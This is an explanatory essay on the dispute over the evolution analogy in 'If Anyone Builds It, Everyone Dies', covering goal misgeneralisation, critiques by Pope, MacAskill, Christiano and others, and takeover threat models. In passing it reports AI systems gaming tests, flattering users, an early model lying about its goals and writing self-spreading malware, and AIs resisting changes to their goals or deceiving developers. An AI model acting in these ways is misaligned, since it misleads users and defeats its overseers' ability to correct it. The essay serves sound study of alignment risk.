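# The dispute over the evolution analogy in "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"

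## The book's argument from evolution

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* is a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares about the danger of superintelligence, meaning AI that is better than any human at almost every mental task. Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has worked on this danger for about two decades, and Soares is its president. Soares's *Eliezer and I wrote a book* announced it for 16 September 2025 and described it as concise, at about 60,000 words, and meant for a broad audience. It was a New York Times bestseller by 25 September, when Bateman and Soares discussed it on the podcast *Will AI Kill Us All?* (2025).

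Yudkowsky and Soares's thesis, as quoted in Lawfare, is that if any company or group builds a superintelligence "using anything remotely like current techniques", and with an understanding of AI at all close to today's, then "everyone, everywhere on Earth, will die". They don't qualify the prediction with "probably", but it depends on those two conditions. In *The Problem*, a 2025 statement produced independently of the book, MIRI expects that safe ways of building such an AI exist in principle, but regards them as a long-term hope and not as something today's developers could use.

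Most of the weight falls on a claim about alignment, which means getting an AI to have the goals and behaviour that its developers intend. Yudkowsky and Soares do not assume that the developers are wicked or careless in what they ask for. They argue that developers who ask for the right thing will still get something else. The case for this is in chapter 4, "You Don't Get What You Train For", and it begins with human evolution. (MIRI's communications team has also assembled MIRI's online resources for the book, which go over the same ground at greater length and in different words.)

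### Two processes that keep whatever works

Natural selection needs only individuals that differ from one another and pass on their differences. Traits that go along with surviving and reproducing become more common. Loosely speaking, the goal of the process is inclusive genetic fitness, which is how well an organism spreads copies of its genes, counting the copies that its relatives carry. A desire spreads if animals that have it leave more copies of their genes, whatever the desire is for.

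Gradient descent, the method that trains neural networks, also changes a system according to its results. A model starts out as billions of random numbers, its weights, which determine how it turns an input such as a question into an output such as an answer. As AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025) explains, an automated procedure then adjusts each weight slightly, according to whether it made the correct answer more or less probable, and repeats this billions of times. Chatbots also go through reinforcement learning, which makes behaviour more likely if it earns a reward, such as a human rater's approval. Developers choose the score and the examples, but they do not write the weights and cannot tell from them what the finished system will pursue. The book therefore describes AIs as "grown, not crafted".

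So far the argument establishes only that the wants are unspecified. MIRI's *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies* uses squirrels to explain why they would also differ from the target. A squirrel could in principle want only to pass on its genes, and bury nuts because it reasons that winter is coming and that starved squirrels do not mate. That reasoning requires a brain with concepts of winter, food and mating and of the links between them, but the ancestors of squirrels had to get through winters long before any such brain existed. A slight urge to hide nuts could arise much more easily, and it spread because it helped them survive.

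MIRI's writers think that gradient descent has the same bias towards whatever mechanism most easily improves the score. They suggest flattery as an example. Training often reinforced chatbots for flattering users, and the result seems to them more like a simple impulse to flatter than a wish to help that sometimes leads to praise. They offer this as a guess, and it can only be a guess, since either motive could produce the same flattering sentence.

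### From sugar to sucralose

Chapter 4 opens with a parable in which two aliens observe the ancestors of humans a million years ago and try to predict what the descendants will want. MIRI's *Reflection and Self-Modification Make It All Harder* names the aliens as Klurl and Trapaucius. As the long essay *IABIED Book Review* retells it, one alien reasons that a process selecting for fitness will produce creatures that care about fitness, and so eat only what nourishes them and have sex only to have children. The other, who turns out to be right, expects a jumble of drives that happened to go along with fitness, which the creatures will keep caring about even after they learn what fitness is.

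In the book's food example, ancestors who found more calories left more descendants, so selection steadily favored finding calories. Giving an animal a concept of nutrition, knowledge of which foods are nutritious, and a desire that responds to that knowledge would have taken many genetic changes at once. Connecting the taste of sugar and fat to an existing pleasure system took far fewer. That taste is a proxy, meaning something that accompanied the selected-for outcome in the past and that the creature comes to want for its own sake. While the environment stayed the same, wanting the proxy led early humans to calories, and someone watching them eat could not have told whether they desired nourishment or sweetness.

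Then people's surroundings changed, mostly because they became clever enough to make foods that had never existed. Engineers call this kind of change distribution shift. It happens when a system meets situations unlike those it was trained in, and they call the new situations off-distribution. People could now choose food for taste alone, and one food they chose was ice cream. According to SuperSummary's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a study guide, Yudkowsky and Soares compare ice cream with bear fat mixed with honey and salt. The mixture has more calories for its weight and also supplies sugar, fat and salt, yet people often prefer ice cream. An alien who had correctly guessed that humans would desire sugar, fat and salt would still have predicted the wrong food.

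Sucralose is a clearer example. It satisfies the taste for sweetness, which was once a proxy for calories, but supplies none. Contraception similarly lets people have sex without producing offspring.

People now know what evolution selected them for, but this has not made them pursue it. MIRI's *Why would an AI steer toward anything other than what it was…* points to sperm and egg banks, which gave people a chance at hundreds of offspring but do not draw long queues of donors. MIRI also ran an online poll asking whether people would pay one dollar so that a million of the next year's babies would each carry one of their chromosomes. Of more than 1,500 respondents, 48.9 percent refused. At $10,000, only 30 percent accepted. (MIRI equates the offer with having 21,739 children, which is a million divided by the 46 chromosomes in a human cell. A child takes only 23 from each parent, so the equivalent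 is nearer 43,000.) MIRI advises against taking the poll very seriously. Yudkowsky's Twitter followers are not a representative sample of humanity, and in the question the offer came from "a shady superbeing" in an alley. The donor banks are better evidence because people face a real choice there.

### A coin at the end of the level

Something similar can happen in a neural network. In goal misgeneralisation, a system keeps its abilities in new situations but pursues a different goal from the one its training was meant to give it. A simple example comes from CoinRun, a video game. In 2022 researchers rewarded an AI agent for reaching a coin, which they always placed at the end of the level, and the agent learned to get there. When they then put the coin in random places, the agent still ran to the end of the level and rarely got the coin.

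*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* does not seem to use this experiment, as *IABIED Book Review* notes with some regret, but the experiment closely fits the book's argument. While the coin stayed at the end of the level, "go to the coin", "go to the end of the level" and "go to a yellow thing" all earned the same reward, so the training contained no signal to favour one over another. When several goals fit equally well, a training method that favours simple solutions may settle on a goal that is simple but wrong.

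This early demonstration used a small agent, a single game and an ambiguity that the experimenters had deliberately introduced. It shows that the effect is not limited to biology, but not how common it is in large models with varied training. The obvious remedy in this case is to vary the coin's position during training too.

The corresponding ambiguity in a chatbot is harder to remove. MIRI contrasts "do what's genuinely helpful" with "do what makes the human say you're being helpful". Both fit the training data, and a rater's approval cannot distinguish them when the rater is mistaken. In Chapter 4, Yudkowsky and Soares imagine that training has given an assistant some inner machinery that points it towards cheerful replies from users. They expect a more capable successor to invent something it likes better than cheerful replies, as humans did with ice cream, and they think no one could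 name that thing in advance.

### Four premises

The chapter does not number its steps, and readers have disagreed about how much of the work the story of evolution is doing. Set out in order, the argument needs four premises:

1. Humans did not come to want what evolution selected for.
2. AI training resembles evolution in the respect that matters: it works on outward results and leaves open which inner drives produce them.
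3. Developers cannot find and remove enough of the resulting complications to make an AI safe. ("Complications" is the book's word for unexpected effects in the link between a mind's training and what it comes to want.)
4. The worst complications appear only once the AI is too capable to correct.

The evolutionary examples directly support premise 1, which is a claim about humans. Many people want children, as MIRI grants, but wanting two children and raising them with love is very different from trying to make as many copies of one's genes as possible.

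Premise 2 is about gradient descent, so no fact about ice cream can establish it. Gradient descent and natural selection differ in obvious ways, and MIRI's *The Problem* concedes that deep learning is much less random than natural selection at finding what works. It argues that the two still share the property that matters, which is that they find minimally adequate, simple solutions first and then build on them. That is a claim about how networks learn, so CoinRun is more relevant to it than sucralose is. The AI researcher Quintin Pope objects to this step, arguing that the human case is not evidence about AI training.

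Evolution provides even less support for premise 3. Nobody noticed early humans' sweet tooth and bred it out, whereas AI developers test and retrain their models. Yudkowsky and Soares recognize that their argument also needs this premise. They write that if all the complications showed up early and had easy solutions, their warning would be that "if any fool builds it, everyone dies".

Support for the argument has to come from AI systems themselves. MIRI's *Aren't developers regularly making their AIs nice and safe and obedient?* argues that good everyday behaviour can't show whether an AI wants to help or has odd drives that usually coincide with helping, because both kinds of AI would behave alike on an ordinary day. MIRI therefore looks at unusual cases and lists many from 2025. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet faked its way past tests on hard programming tasks. ChatGPT became extremely flattering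 after an update, and chatbots fed the delusions of vulnerable users even though they could say, when asked, that doing so is harmful.

One item on the list supports both sides, because developers found the complication and reduced it without removing it. An early version of Claude Opus 4, another Anthropic model, lied about its goals and tried to write self-spreading malware. Anthropic caught this before release and reported that the final version behaved roughly like other models on the market, but it also found that extreme actions, while rare, were still more common than in earlier models. In his review of the book, the philosopher Will MacAskill asks whether such partial repairs could ever add up to enough.

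The human case gives premise 4 some support. Yudkowsky made the basic point with condoms and cookies in an earlier essay, *Thou Art Godshatter*. In "AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities" (2022), a numbered list of reasons to expect advanced AI to be fatal, he added a point about timing, which *Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength, not the selection target* quotes and disputes. He wrote that humans did not break with reproductive fitness when they took up farming, some 40,000 years into a 50,000-year rise, but later, with a burst of technology that included contraception. If AI follows that pattern, its behaviour could match its training for most of its development and then stop matching when its options widen.

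The book argues that problems could also appear late because an AI may become able to reflect on itself and change. MIRI argues that such an AI would judge its drives by the preferences it already has, just as people who reflect on their lives do not decide to spend them at a donor clinic to have as many offspring as possible. If developers instilled curiosity in an AI that did not value being curious, it might notice that the impulse is a crude substitute for calculating the value of new information, and delete it. Testing an earlier model that could not yet alter itself would not reveal this.

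But premise 4 also requires that by then nobody can step in, and evolution has no parallel to this, because no one tried and failed to correct humans. MIRI argues separately that an AI pursuing a goal has reason to resist any change to that goal, since the change would make the goal less likely to be achieved. The book's division between Before, when people could still correct a misaligned AI, and After, when it could kill everyone, belongs to this part of the case.

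From its four premises, chapter 4 concludes that the preferences of a mature AI will be "practically impossible to predict" and "vanishingly unlikely to be aligned with our own". *IABIED Book Review* defends making both claims by comparing training to a lottery, in which a player can't predict the winning number but can still be confident of losing. The comparison shows that the two claims are compatible, but applying it to AI assumes that training picks goals almost as blindly as a lottery picks numbers, which is much of what premises 2 and 3 are meant to prove.

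The book makes the further step from strange goals to human extinction in chapter 5. People who clear the forests where orangutans live wish the animals no harm but have other uses for the land. Yudkowsky and Soares expect that a superintelligence with strange goals would likewise use humanity's land, energy and matter for its own ends.

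## Whether human evolution is evidence about AI training

Writers on machine learning still use human evolution to explain how a trained system can end up with goals of its own. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) gives contraception and the taste for sweet food as a famous example of a mesa-optimiser, meaning a trained system that pursues an objective, which may not match the one it was trained on. Few critics of Yudkowsky and Soares deny that the two objectives can differ. The critics dispute that the history of one species is evidence of how often this will happen in AI, and some deny that it happened to humans in any way that matters.

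### Eight billion humans

Premise 1 holds that humans did not come to want what evolution selected for. Jacob Cannell, who writes about AI and the brain, argues in *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* (2023) that this overlooks how successfully humans have reproduced. He measures success by the number of copies of human genes in the world. If a typical great ape species scores 1, he puts humans above 10,000. That is roughly right, since there are about eight billion people and at most a few hundred thousand chimpanzees. Failure would be a score of zero, which a species would reach if it became too clever to bother reproducing and died out. If that were common, Cannell would expect archaeologists to find the ruins of earlier clever species, and they have found none.

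The missing ruins are weak evidence. They would be missing too if clever species hardly ever arose, as one reader pointed out to Cannell.

Cannell also argues that contraception was not a sudden, late change, since devices like condoms are at least 5,000 years old. People limited their families in harsher ways long before that. The Ache, a foraging people of Paraguay, killed about a fifth of their children, because adults who are always on the move can carry very few. Bugos and McCarthy recorded 54 infanticides in 141 births among the Ayoreo, foragers in Bolivia. Farming families, whose children can soon be put to work, tend to be larger. So people may always have weighed children against other things, and a modern couple who stop at two may be doing the same in richer surroundings.

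This counts against Yudkowsky's claim that humans departed from reproductive fitness only late, during a period of rapid technological change. It does little to weaken premise 1. A forager who gives up a newborn to keep an older child alive may leave more descendants as a result. And the book itself claims that evolution produced creatures with several drives, which they trade off against one another.

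Cannell's choice of measure is a more serious problem for his argument. Natural selection favours genes that become more common relative to their rivals, even when the total population shrinks. A critic who writes as TekhneMakre gave the example of a gene A that makes its carriers reproduce slightly more, while every copy of it makes the whole species reproduce slightly less. Gene B does the reverse. In a species that has already filled its niche, selection will spread A to every member and eliminate B, whether or not the species then dies out. Cannell replied that groups and species also compete, which limits the spread of genes like A, and that humans do well on any reasonable measure. TekhneMakre answered that selection within a species is much stronger than that competition, and that it does not favour large populations.

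The two continued in a dialogue, *Are humans misaligned with evolution?* (2023), where the critic made some concessions. Evolution has no preferences about the long-run future, so humans cannot be misaligned with it in the way that an AI could be misaligned with its developers. The dialogue left intact the simpler observation that a process that selected very hard for one thing produced a planner that pursues something else, which is all Premise 1 requires.

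Soares has defended the analogy with thought experiments. Suppose someone offers to kill you and use your atoms to build a thing that will spread your particular genes as well as those atoms possibly can. A creature that wanted genetic fitness would consider this about the best offer possible, but Soares expects people to find it abhorrent. In a milder version, someone offers to replace your enjoyment of beautiful scenery with a module that calculates which places are safe and have plenty of food. If you object that a love of art attracts mates, the offer also includes just enough extra attractiveness to compensate. Soares also asks whether people would stop loving their children if the children moved onto computers and no longer had genomes.

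The cases are fanciful, but they separate wanting children from wanting copies of one's genes, which everyday situations seldom do. They do not undermine premise 1, which Soares treats as the uncontroversial part. He separately defends the claim that the future would not be good if an AI cared about goodness only in the way that people care about genetic fitness.

Cannell's population figures bear on that second claim. Humans have pursued their own goals for some ten thousand years, yet their genes have multiplied enormously, so a mismatch in goals need not bring ruin. TekhneMakre answers that this growth was a by-product. People wanted technology for their own purposes, it happened to keep more of them alive, and some already hope to leave biology behind. Cannell doesn't count such hopes as evidence, because they concern a future that has not happened. But he accepts that the comparison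 depends on a large population whose extremes cancel out. If the first AI to pass some threshold could take over the world by itself, that would be like a single medieval person doing so by magic. He puts the chance that human genes would still do reasonably well under such a ruler at somewhere between 50 and 90 percent, and says this scenario, which is much closer to what Yudkowsky and Soares fear, has a high risk of doom.

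### Learning that dies with the learner

Pope's objection is to premise 2, that AI training resembles evolution in the respect that matters. In *My Objections to “We’re All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky”* (2023), a reply to a podcast interview, he divides every learning system into three levels:

| Level | What it does | In humans | In AIs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | Sets up the learning process | Genome | Training code |
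| Middle | Stores what the system has learned | Connections between brain cells | Weights |
| Bottom | Applies it to the present situation | Brain activity | Activations, the temporary values a network computes from each input |

Natural selection works on the top level, the genome, which determines which regions a brain has, how its connections change with experience, and which experiences count as rewarding. The genome also wires a few circuits directly, such as those that regulate the heartbeat, but people learn nearly everything else during their lives, and Pope thinks this includes their values. Gradient descent works on the middle level, because it changes the weights themselves.

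Pope uses this difference to explain why human abilities rose so suddenly. That rise looks like a precedent for the "sharp left turn", Soares's hypothesis that an AI's abilities will suddenly extend to many new domains while its alignment does not. Selection had improved the brains of apes very slowly, and then humans transformed the planet very quickly by evolutionary standards.

Pope traces the jump to a peculiarity of animal learning, which is that most of what animals learn during their lives is lost when they die. Only a generation's genes carry over to the next, in slightly altered proportions. Humans got around this when they began to pass on part of their learning through culture.

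He estimates that culture advances roughly 100,000 times faster than biological evolution. If a brain makes two updates a second, it makes around 1.2 billion over a generation of 20 years (about 630 million seconds), while natural selection makes one. If only 1/10,000 of what each generation learns passes into lasting culture, that is still the equivalent of about 120,000 updates per generation.

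The inputs are guesses. Pope intends two updates a second as a low estimate, and he assumes that a brain update accumulates at least as much information as a genetic one. Nobody has measured the 1/10,000. But the conclusion would hold even with large errors in these figures. If only one part in a million survived, culture would still be about 1,200 times faster. The comparison also assumes that a change in someone's brain and a change in a species' gene pool are amounts of the same thing, which is harder to be sure of.

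AI developers have no such wasted learning to recover. They spend most of their computing power on one large training run and keep the weights it produces. Pope argues that to repeat evolution's jump, they would have to build an inner learner whose own training signal did not include what they wanted, give it about a billion times as much optimisation as the outer process, and let it run unsupervised. That would be a poor use of computing power even for someone who cared only about ability. Researchers have tried milder forms of nested learning. One method used 10 to 40 times more computation in the inner loop than in the outer one, and a later team got about the same performance after removing nearly all of the inner-loop computation. Developers do train each new model from scratch, but each uses so much more computation than the last that reusing the old work would not produce a jump as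 large as the human one.

He allows that AI could still advance very fast if AIs take over AI research or start to gather their own training data. He expects either change to be less abrupt than the human one, and to leave people time to experiment on the AI systems that exist at that point. One reader was unconvinced, because human abilities seem to have jumped a second time, once enough modern humans lived together. Losing less knowledge when people die does not obviously explain that second jump.

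Pope's argument is about ability. If he is right, premise 4 loses its best historical precedent, since human history is no longer a reason to expect that an AI will abruptly outgrow the people overseeing it. His arithmetic does not affect the claim about goals, because an AI that improves steadily can still have the wrong goal from early on, as the CoinRun agent did without any leap in ability.

### Gazelles and ice cream

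Pope's argument about goals also starts from the three levels. The book's story treats the ancestral environment as training and the modern world as deployment. Pope instead describes ancient and modern humans as two separate training runs on different data, because people alive today did not learn in the ancestral environment. Each person starts life as a new learner, with a brain set up by the genome but not yet shaped by experience. People were rewarded for pursuing gazelles in one run and ice cream in the other, so it is no surprise that they turned out differently. Two learners trained on different data usually diverge more than a single learner does when its surroundings change. Treating the first case as the second therefore makes AI look less predictable than it is.

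Pope treats eating ice cream as ordinary reinforcement learning. Selection gave people brain circuits that deliver reward for sugar, fat and salt. When a person today eats ice cream, the circuits fire and the person becomes more inclined to eat it again. On this account, nothing has generalised wrongly, and anyone who knew what the circuits respond to could have predicted the result. Pope's lesson for AI is "don't reward your AIs for taking bad actions". He adds that this is not easy, because developers often use a learned reward function and do not know exactly what it rewards.

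This is a convincing account of how a person comes to like ice cream. It doesn't resolve the problem with the earlier step, in which selection shaped the reward circuits, since the same circuits also reward people for eating sucralose. The person learned exactly what the circuits rewarded, but the reward no longer matched what selection favoured. If a developer's reward function goes wrong in the same way, it doesn't help that the AI learned it faithfully.

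Pope explains the earlier step by arguing that ancestral humans had no concept of inclusive genetic fitness, so selection could not favour brains that attached desire to it. He compares evolution's task to landing a plane at a particular airport when you can only alter the shape of its fuselage at takeoff and don't know where the airport is. By contrast, gradient descent can act on an AI's values directly, and the AI will presumably have some concept of human values before training ends.

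This is Pope's most direct challenge to premise 2. It weakens any inference from human evolution to AI training by identifying a cause of the human outcome that AI training need not share. It does not establish that an AI with a concept of kindness will come to want to be kind. Pope himself thinks that training a network on an objective almost never gives it the goal of maximising that objective. He argues that language models predict text without wanting to, much as water runs downhill without wanting to get lower. Taken literally, that is very close to "You Don't Get What You Train For". He differs from Yudkowsky and Soares in expecting the system to get tendencies that stay close to the behaviour that earned reward, rather than something no one could name in advance.

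His objection does not apply to CoinRun, because that experiment trained a single network by gradient descent and then tested it in a changed environment, with no genome and no second training run.

The three-level table can also be disputed. Buckman's *Gradient Descent Is Not Learning, But Evolution* compares gradient descent to evolution, and what a model picks up from its prompt to learning. The comparison with evolution has some mathematical support. Under a few assumptions, the expected change in a trait under natural selection follows the gradient of fitness, so gradient descent computes the same kind of step much more efficiently. If Buckman is right, a trained model reading something new resembles a person tasting ice cream for the first time, and the book's comparison is viable again.

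Which mapping fits better depends on when an AI does most of its learning. A chatbot that answers short questions got nearly all its knowledge and habits from gradient descent, which fits Pope's mapping. An AI that kept learning from its own experience for months after release would fit Buckman's better. Its developers would have set up the learner and its rewards, and it would then meet situations they had never seen. Unlike evolution, they could watch what it learned and intervene. Pope and Nora Belrose, another AI researcher, later argued in "AI is easy to control" that these abilities make a great difference. *Selective breeding as a better analogy for gradient descent* likewise replaces evolution with a breeder who has intentions.

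### Friendship in 750 megabytes

*Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, one of MIRI's online resources for the book, accepts that natural selection tunes a genome while gradient descent tunes every parameter of the AI's mind. It stresses that all the information selection accumulated about building humans had to fit into 3 billion DNA bases, or about 750 megabytes, much of it repetitive junk, and that selection could add only a handful of bits per generation. For each batch of text, gradient descent calculates how a small change in each of billions of parameters would have affected the AI's predictions. On MIRI's account, it can learn more from a thousand batches than selection writes into genes in a thousand generations.

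From this they draw a more pessimistic conclusion than Pope does. They argue that human ancestors did better if others took them for good friends. A genome is too small to encode a complete guide to lying, and one simple way to make a creature seem like a good friend is to make it one. Gradient descent can instill a vast number of conversational patterns, so it can produce friendly talk without any underlying friendship, just as a person can predict what a drunk will say without drinking. *Human Values Are Contingent* describes friendship as a distant echo of the need for allies in a tribe, which played no part in how an AI is made.

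This is a good reason not to expect AIs to become kind in the way that humans did, but it does less to defend the analogy. If the two processes shape motives so differently, human evolution is poor evidence either way, and MIRI's writers themselves caution against generic comparisons with biology. Their reply is also in some tension with the argument about squirrels. That argument works only if gradient descent, like natural selection, favours whatever crude mechanism is easiest to find, but here they write that selection favours simple solutions "much more sharply". A weaker pull towards simplicity might let training reach the intended goal more often, or it might equally open up a wider range of unintended ones, and we cannot tell which from the comparison with evolution.

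Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who reviewed the sharp-left-turn debate in 2025, had earlier commented on the analogy under Cannell's essay. He argued that humans show that a system trained on some reward will not necessarily want what the reward measures, but not that it never will, since somebody almost certainly does want to maximise their genetic fitness. It remains open how likely an AI is to fail catastrophically at its intended goal if its developers take no particular care. Byrnes thinks evolution doesn't help answer that, because the answer depends on the learning algorithm. Like Pope, he thinks a brain's learning within one lifetime is a much closer comparison.

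Byrnes guessed about 50 percent for the algorithms he expects to produce human-level AI, which he thinks will differ from both evolution and today's chatbots. He supposed that Soares would say about 90 percent. Byrnes's own estimate of overall doom was much higher than 50 percent, but for other reasons. He reserves the human example for people who believe that reinforcement learning cannot go wrong in this way at all, and who dismiss CoinRun because the agent was too simple to understand what its reward was for.

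## Whether developers can aim better than evolution did

Byrnes's guess of 50 percent was for developers who take no particular care. Premise 3 is that even careful developers will fail to find and remove enough of the complications that training introduces. Evolution never looked for complications, so whether the premise is true depends largely on what developers can do that evolution could not.

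### Every number in the network

Belrose and Pope's "AI is easy to control" (2023) contrasts AI developers with parents. Nobody can read or adjust all the connections in a child's brain, so parents have to work from the outside, with role models, rewards and punishments. Belrose and Pope think this works strikingly well, since most people absorb the values of their culture. But it is unreliable, and some children rebel by doing the opposite of what their parents want. Developers can read every weight in a network and adjust it by gradient descent. They can also restore an AI to an earlier state and repeat an experiment as often as they like. Belrose and Pope put the risk of human extinction from AI at 1 percent.

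Their boldest claim is that if an AI were secretly planning to kill people, gradient descent would tend to remove the plan, because it could rebuild the circuitry behind it into something that improves the AI's performance. Pope has argued elsewhere that networks are biased towards the shortest circuits that do a job. An AI that wanted something unrelated, and had to work out each time that it had better behave, would presumably need a longer circuit than one that simply behaved.

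That may well be true of a plan that is not used during training. But it does not apply to a drive that is useful during training and leads to different behavior afterwards, as the taste for sugar did.

Byrnes, in *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose* (2023), points out that a person can harbour a secret desire for years without the brain overwriting it. He suspects that brains edit their desires by a much cruder method than gradient descent. If so, his example is a reason to worry about the brain-like AI he expects, but not much of a reason to worry about chatbots. Brain-like AI would also keep learning, so developers could no longer fully trust their earlier experiments on it once it had learned something new. For AI trained much as today's chatbots are, Byrnes finds many of the claims in Pope and Belrose's essay plausible, but he finds many pessimistic claims plausible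 too. Belrose replied that the essay's arguments require only that developers can optimise the AI's internals directly, whether or not it is a language model.

Soares skimmed the essay before writing *Quick takes on “AI is easy to control”* (2023), in which he objects that having the weights is very different from understanding them. He also expects that anyone who did come to understand them would learn how to make AIs more capable before learning how to align them. He compares the good behaviour of current systems to that of squirrels that reproduce well. Squirrels have not invented birth control, but he argues that this is no evidence about what they would do if they were clever enough to invent it.

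Pope answered that Soares had misread the essay. Its point about open access to the weights was that gradient descent can steer a network even if nobody understands how the network works. Soares had also said the essay confused an AI that knows what people want with one that cares. Pope replied that the argument was about which kind of network would come first. Human values are easy for a network to learn and to connect to its decisions, Pope argued, so as networks improve, an aligned one should arrive before one that could destroy civilisation.

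Pope is right that developers can steer an AI without understanding it, and they have done so with every chatbot on the market. But gradient descent steers the AI towards whatever score the developers compute. If a rater's approval differs from real helpfulness only in situations that training never included, control over each weight does not help developers choose between them. Pope's claim about order would solve this problem if it were true, but nobody can check it directly without an AI of the kind whose safety is in question.

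Pope does not think that jailbreaks, prompts that users write to get a chatbot to ignore its developers' rules, show that developers have less control than he and Belrose suppose. He argues that a chatbot typically obeys whoever applied a control technique last, and the user acts after the developer. He compares calling AI uncontrollable on this evidence to watching table tennis and concluding that the balls have an inherent tendency to reverse direction. This is a fair point about whether someone can steer the AI, but it is less reassuring to a developer who wants the AI to keep behaving well when the public uses it.

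### What evolution was not trying to do

In a review of the book posted on X in 2025, MacAskill accepts the evolution analogy as a way to give a layperson the gist of AI training, or to show that training does not guarantee the intended behaviour in situations unlike those it covered, but he objects to using it to measure how hard alignment is. He argues that evolution was not trying, in any meaningful sense, to produce creatures that would pursue genetic fitness in unfamiliar environments, whereas developers will be trying to do the equivalent with AI.

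He lists four things developers can do that evolution could not. They can observe an AI in a very wide range of environments, including some chosen because they expect trouble there. They can shape an individual mind in detail throughout its training, whereas evolution had to select among randomly varied genomes. They can look inside the AI with interpretability tools, which give at least a partial view of how it works. And they can train AIs away from wanting to replicate or gain power, desires that evolution rewarded intensely.

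The list is persuasive for the book's own example, since a developer in evolution's position could have tested early humans with sucralose. Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but was speaking only for himself, made a similar point in a December 2025 talk. He argued that people who use condoms aren't hiding anything from evolution, so it could have discovered the problem with a simple test. "Evolution did so little red teaming," he said, referring to tests meant to provoke bad behaviour. He added that developers lose much of this advantage if an AI behaves well to mislead them.

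MIRI's worry about AIs seeking power has never depended on AIs inheriting a taste for it. An AI with almost any long-term goal could find power useful, even if training had removed that taste. So although AI training need not reproduce the ambition that natural selection gave humans, this answers less of MIRI's worry than it seems to.

MacAskill also rejects arguments based on the number of possible bad goals. He writes that most directions in which someone could fire a gun would miss the target, but that this is little evidence about whether someone who is aiming will miss. Max Harms, an alignment researcher at MIRI, agrees that the vast number of possible goals proves nothing by itself. Harms thinks the argument also needs the claim that developers' aim is poor.

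### Animals bred for friendliness

Before the book came out, Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, called natural selection a relatively weak analogy for AI training because developers can shape training deliberately. He suggested animal breeding instead. If someone bred humans to be friendly and to accept correction, Christiano expects they would quite likely have both traits across the range of things that humans now do. If the smartest of these friendly humans kept running the breeding programme carefully, he thinks it might break down only very far beyond current human abilities.

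So Christiano's comparison also predicts an eventual failure, but a late one, and it matters a great deal who is in charge until then. This conclusion is much more tentative than the book's. One reader complained that MIRI had never answered the comparison, although Yudkowsky had called Christiano's post as a whole a solid contribution.

A MIRI staff member then gave a personal answer, using tigers and pugs as examples. A tiger's bright orange coat would be poor camouflage if deer saw colours as people do, but deer can barely tell orange from green, so the colour was free to drift. Developers may likewise miss some feature of an AI that their tests do not measure. Dog breeders start with an animal whose traits are mostly fixed and familiar, yet they could not produce pugs without breathing problems. The pug example is less convincing than the tiger, because breeders could hear the breathing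 problems and carried on, while the worry about AI is over faults that no test detects.

The same reader objected to the idea behind the tiger, that a vast number of different AIs would pass the same tests and nobody can say which one training will produce. The reader argued that networks favour simple solutions and that separate training runs produce more similar results than this idea suggests. Draxler and colleagues showed in 2018 that networks from different runs can be joined by a continuous path along which performance stays good. Moschella and colleagues found in 2022 that models trained on different data develop much the same internal representations. Chapter 4, by contrast, suggests that an AI's preferences might be chaotic enough to come out differently each time. If the reader is right, the developers' difficulty is choosing data that imply the behaviour they want, which they can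 study by experiment.

This helps developers, because they can investigate a fault that recurs. It does not guarantee that the simplest solution is the intended one. Ilyas and colleagues found in 2019 that when image classifiers misread subtly altered pictures, the cause is often a real pattern in the training data that people do not notice. The reader who raised this argument accepts that there is no such guarantee, and still thinks it quite probable that everyone dies.

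In a different reply, one commenter grants that breeding works but argues that the comparison stops too early, because no breeder has ever given a dog the power to remake the world. Humans started with few options and gained that power, and AIs would go through a similar change if they moved from answering questions to running their own industry without people. The commenter adds that it is hard to test how an AI would behave after such a change. Someone who wanted to know how a man would behave as emperor of the galaxy could make him emperor, but then it would be too late. They could also try to convince him that he was already emperor, but he would not believe it.

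Christiano's comparison partly allows for this, since his breeders keep working as abilities grow. But they would have to notice trouble while they were still in charge, and according to the reply, they could not.

### A single training run or a whole laboratory

Jeremy Gillen accused MacAskill of attacking an argument that the book does not make. Gillen reads the book as using evolution and its AI examples to support only the modest claim that the link between training and wants is complicated and poorly understood. In his view, the book's conclusion also needs premises 3 and 4, including complications that appear only after long reflection or once an AI has built other AIs. He says MacAskill omits those premises and so presents the analogy as if it alone supported the conclusion.

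Gillen adds that MacAskill's differences concern the entire process of building an AI, in which people inspect results and try again, whereas the analogy concerns a single run of gradient descent with nobody intervening. He allows that the four abilities could answer the later premises, two by detecting complications and two by fixing them. But he thinks the oddities of current AIs show how badly both the detecting and the fixing are going.

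Gillen's critics were not persuaded. One replied that the book never carefully separates a single run from the whole development process, and that very few readers would interpret its argument as Gillen does. The critic said that if Yudkowsky and Soares meant something so narrow, they needed to explain what happens when developers examine intermediate results and make changes, and could not remember them doing so. Gillen couldn't remember such an explanation either, but thought the omission mattered little in a book for a general audience.

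Gillen has the stronger argument about logic. MacAskill's list does not show that training delivers the intended goal, and is properly an objection to premise 3. But it is a serious objection, and calling it misdirected does not answer it. The book's hardest cases might answer it, if tests really cannot detect complications that appear only after long reflection.

Harms agrees with MacAskill that the analogy has limited value and that developers could train an AI to be somewhat robust to new situations, but he doubts that they will. He thinks any serious plan has to start with a fairly simple, well-understood goal that would not be catastrophic if the AI pursued it with far more power than expected. Developers would then train the AI in many environments, some of them hostile, on the suspicion that it had not really absorbed the goal. Finally, they would test it in strange new situations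 where they could still check the right answer, and start over if it failed. Harms predicts that the company that builds the first human-level AI will not put much effort into this, and he has offered to bet on it.

This moves the dispute from what is possible to how companies behave, where evolution is no guide. It also weakens premise 3 from "developers cannot" to "developers in a race will not", and rules or incentives could change that.

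Rob Bensinger, who also works at MIRI, wrote the longest reply to MacAskill. He says that the book discusses the differences between evolution and engineering and does not rest its main case on the comparison. In his view, evolution illustrates one specific point, that the link between a training target and what a mind wants once it is much smarter is "complex and contingent by default". He calls it a historical accident that researchers first noticed this by thinking about evolution. Restating the argument without evolution, he says that training for success tends to produce minds with many internal forces that happen to balance when the AI is succeeding at its training tasks. He sees many signs of such forces in today's AIs. He argues that companies' fixes hide the symptoms but leave the forces in place, so a model they have worked hard to make behave well misbehaves when users switch to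 Portuguese.

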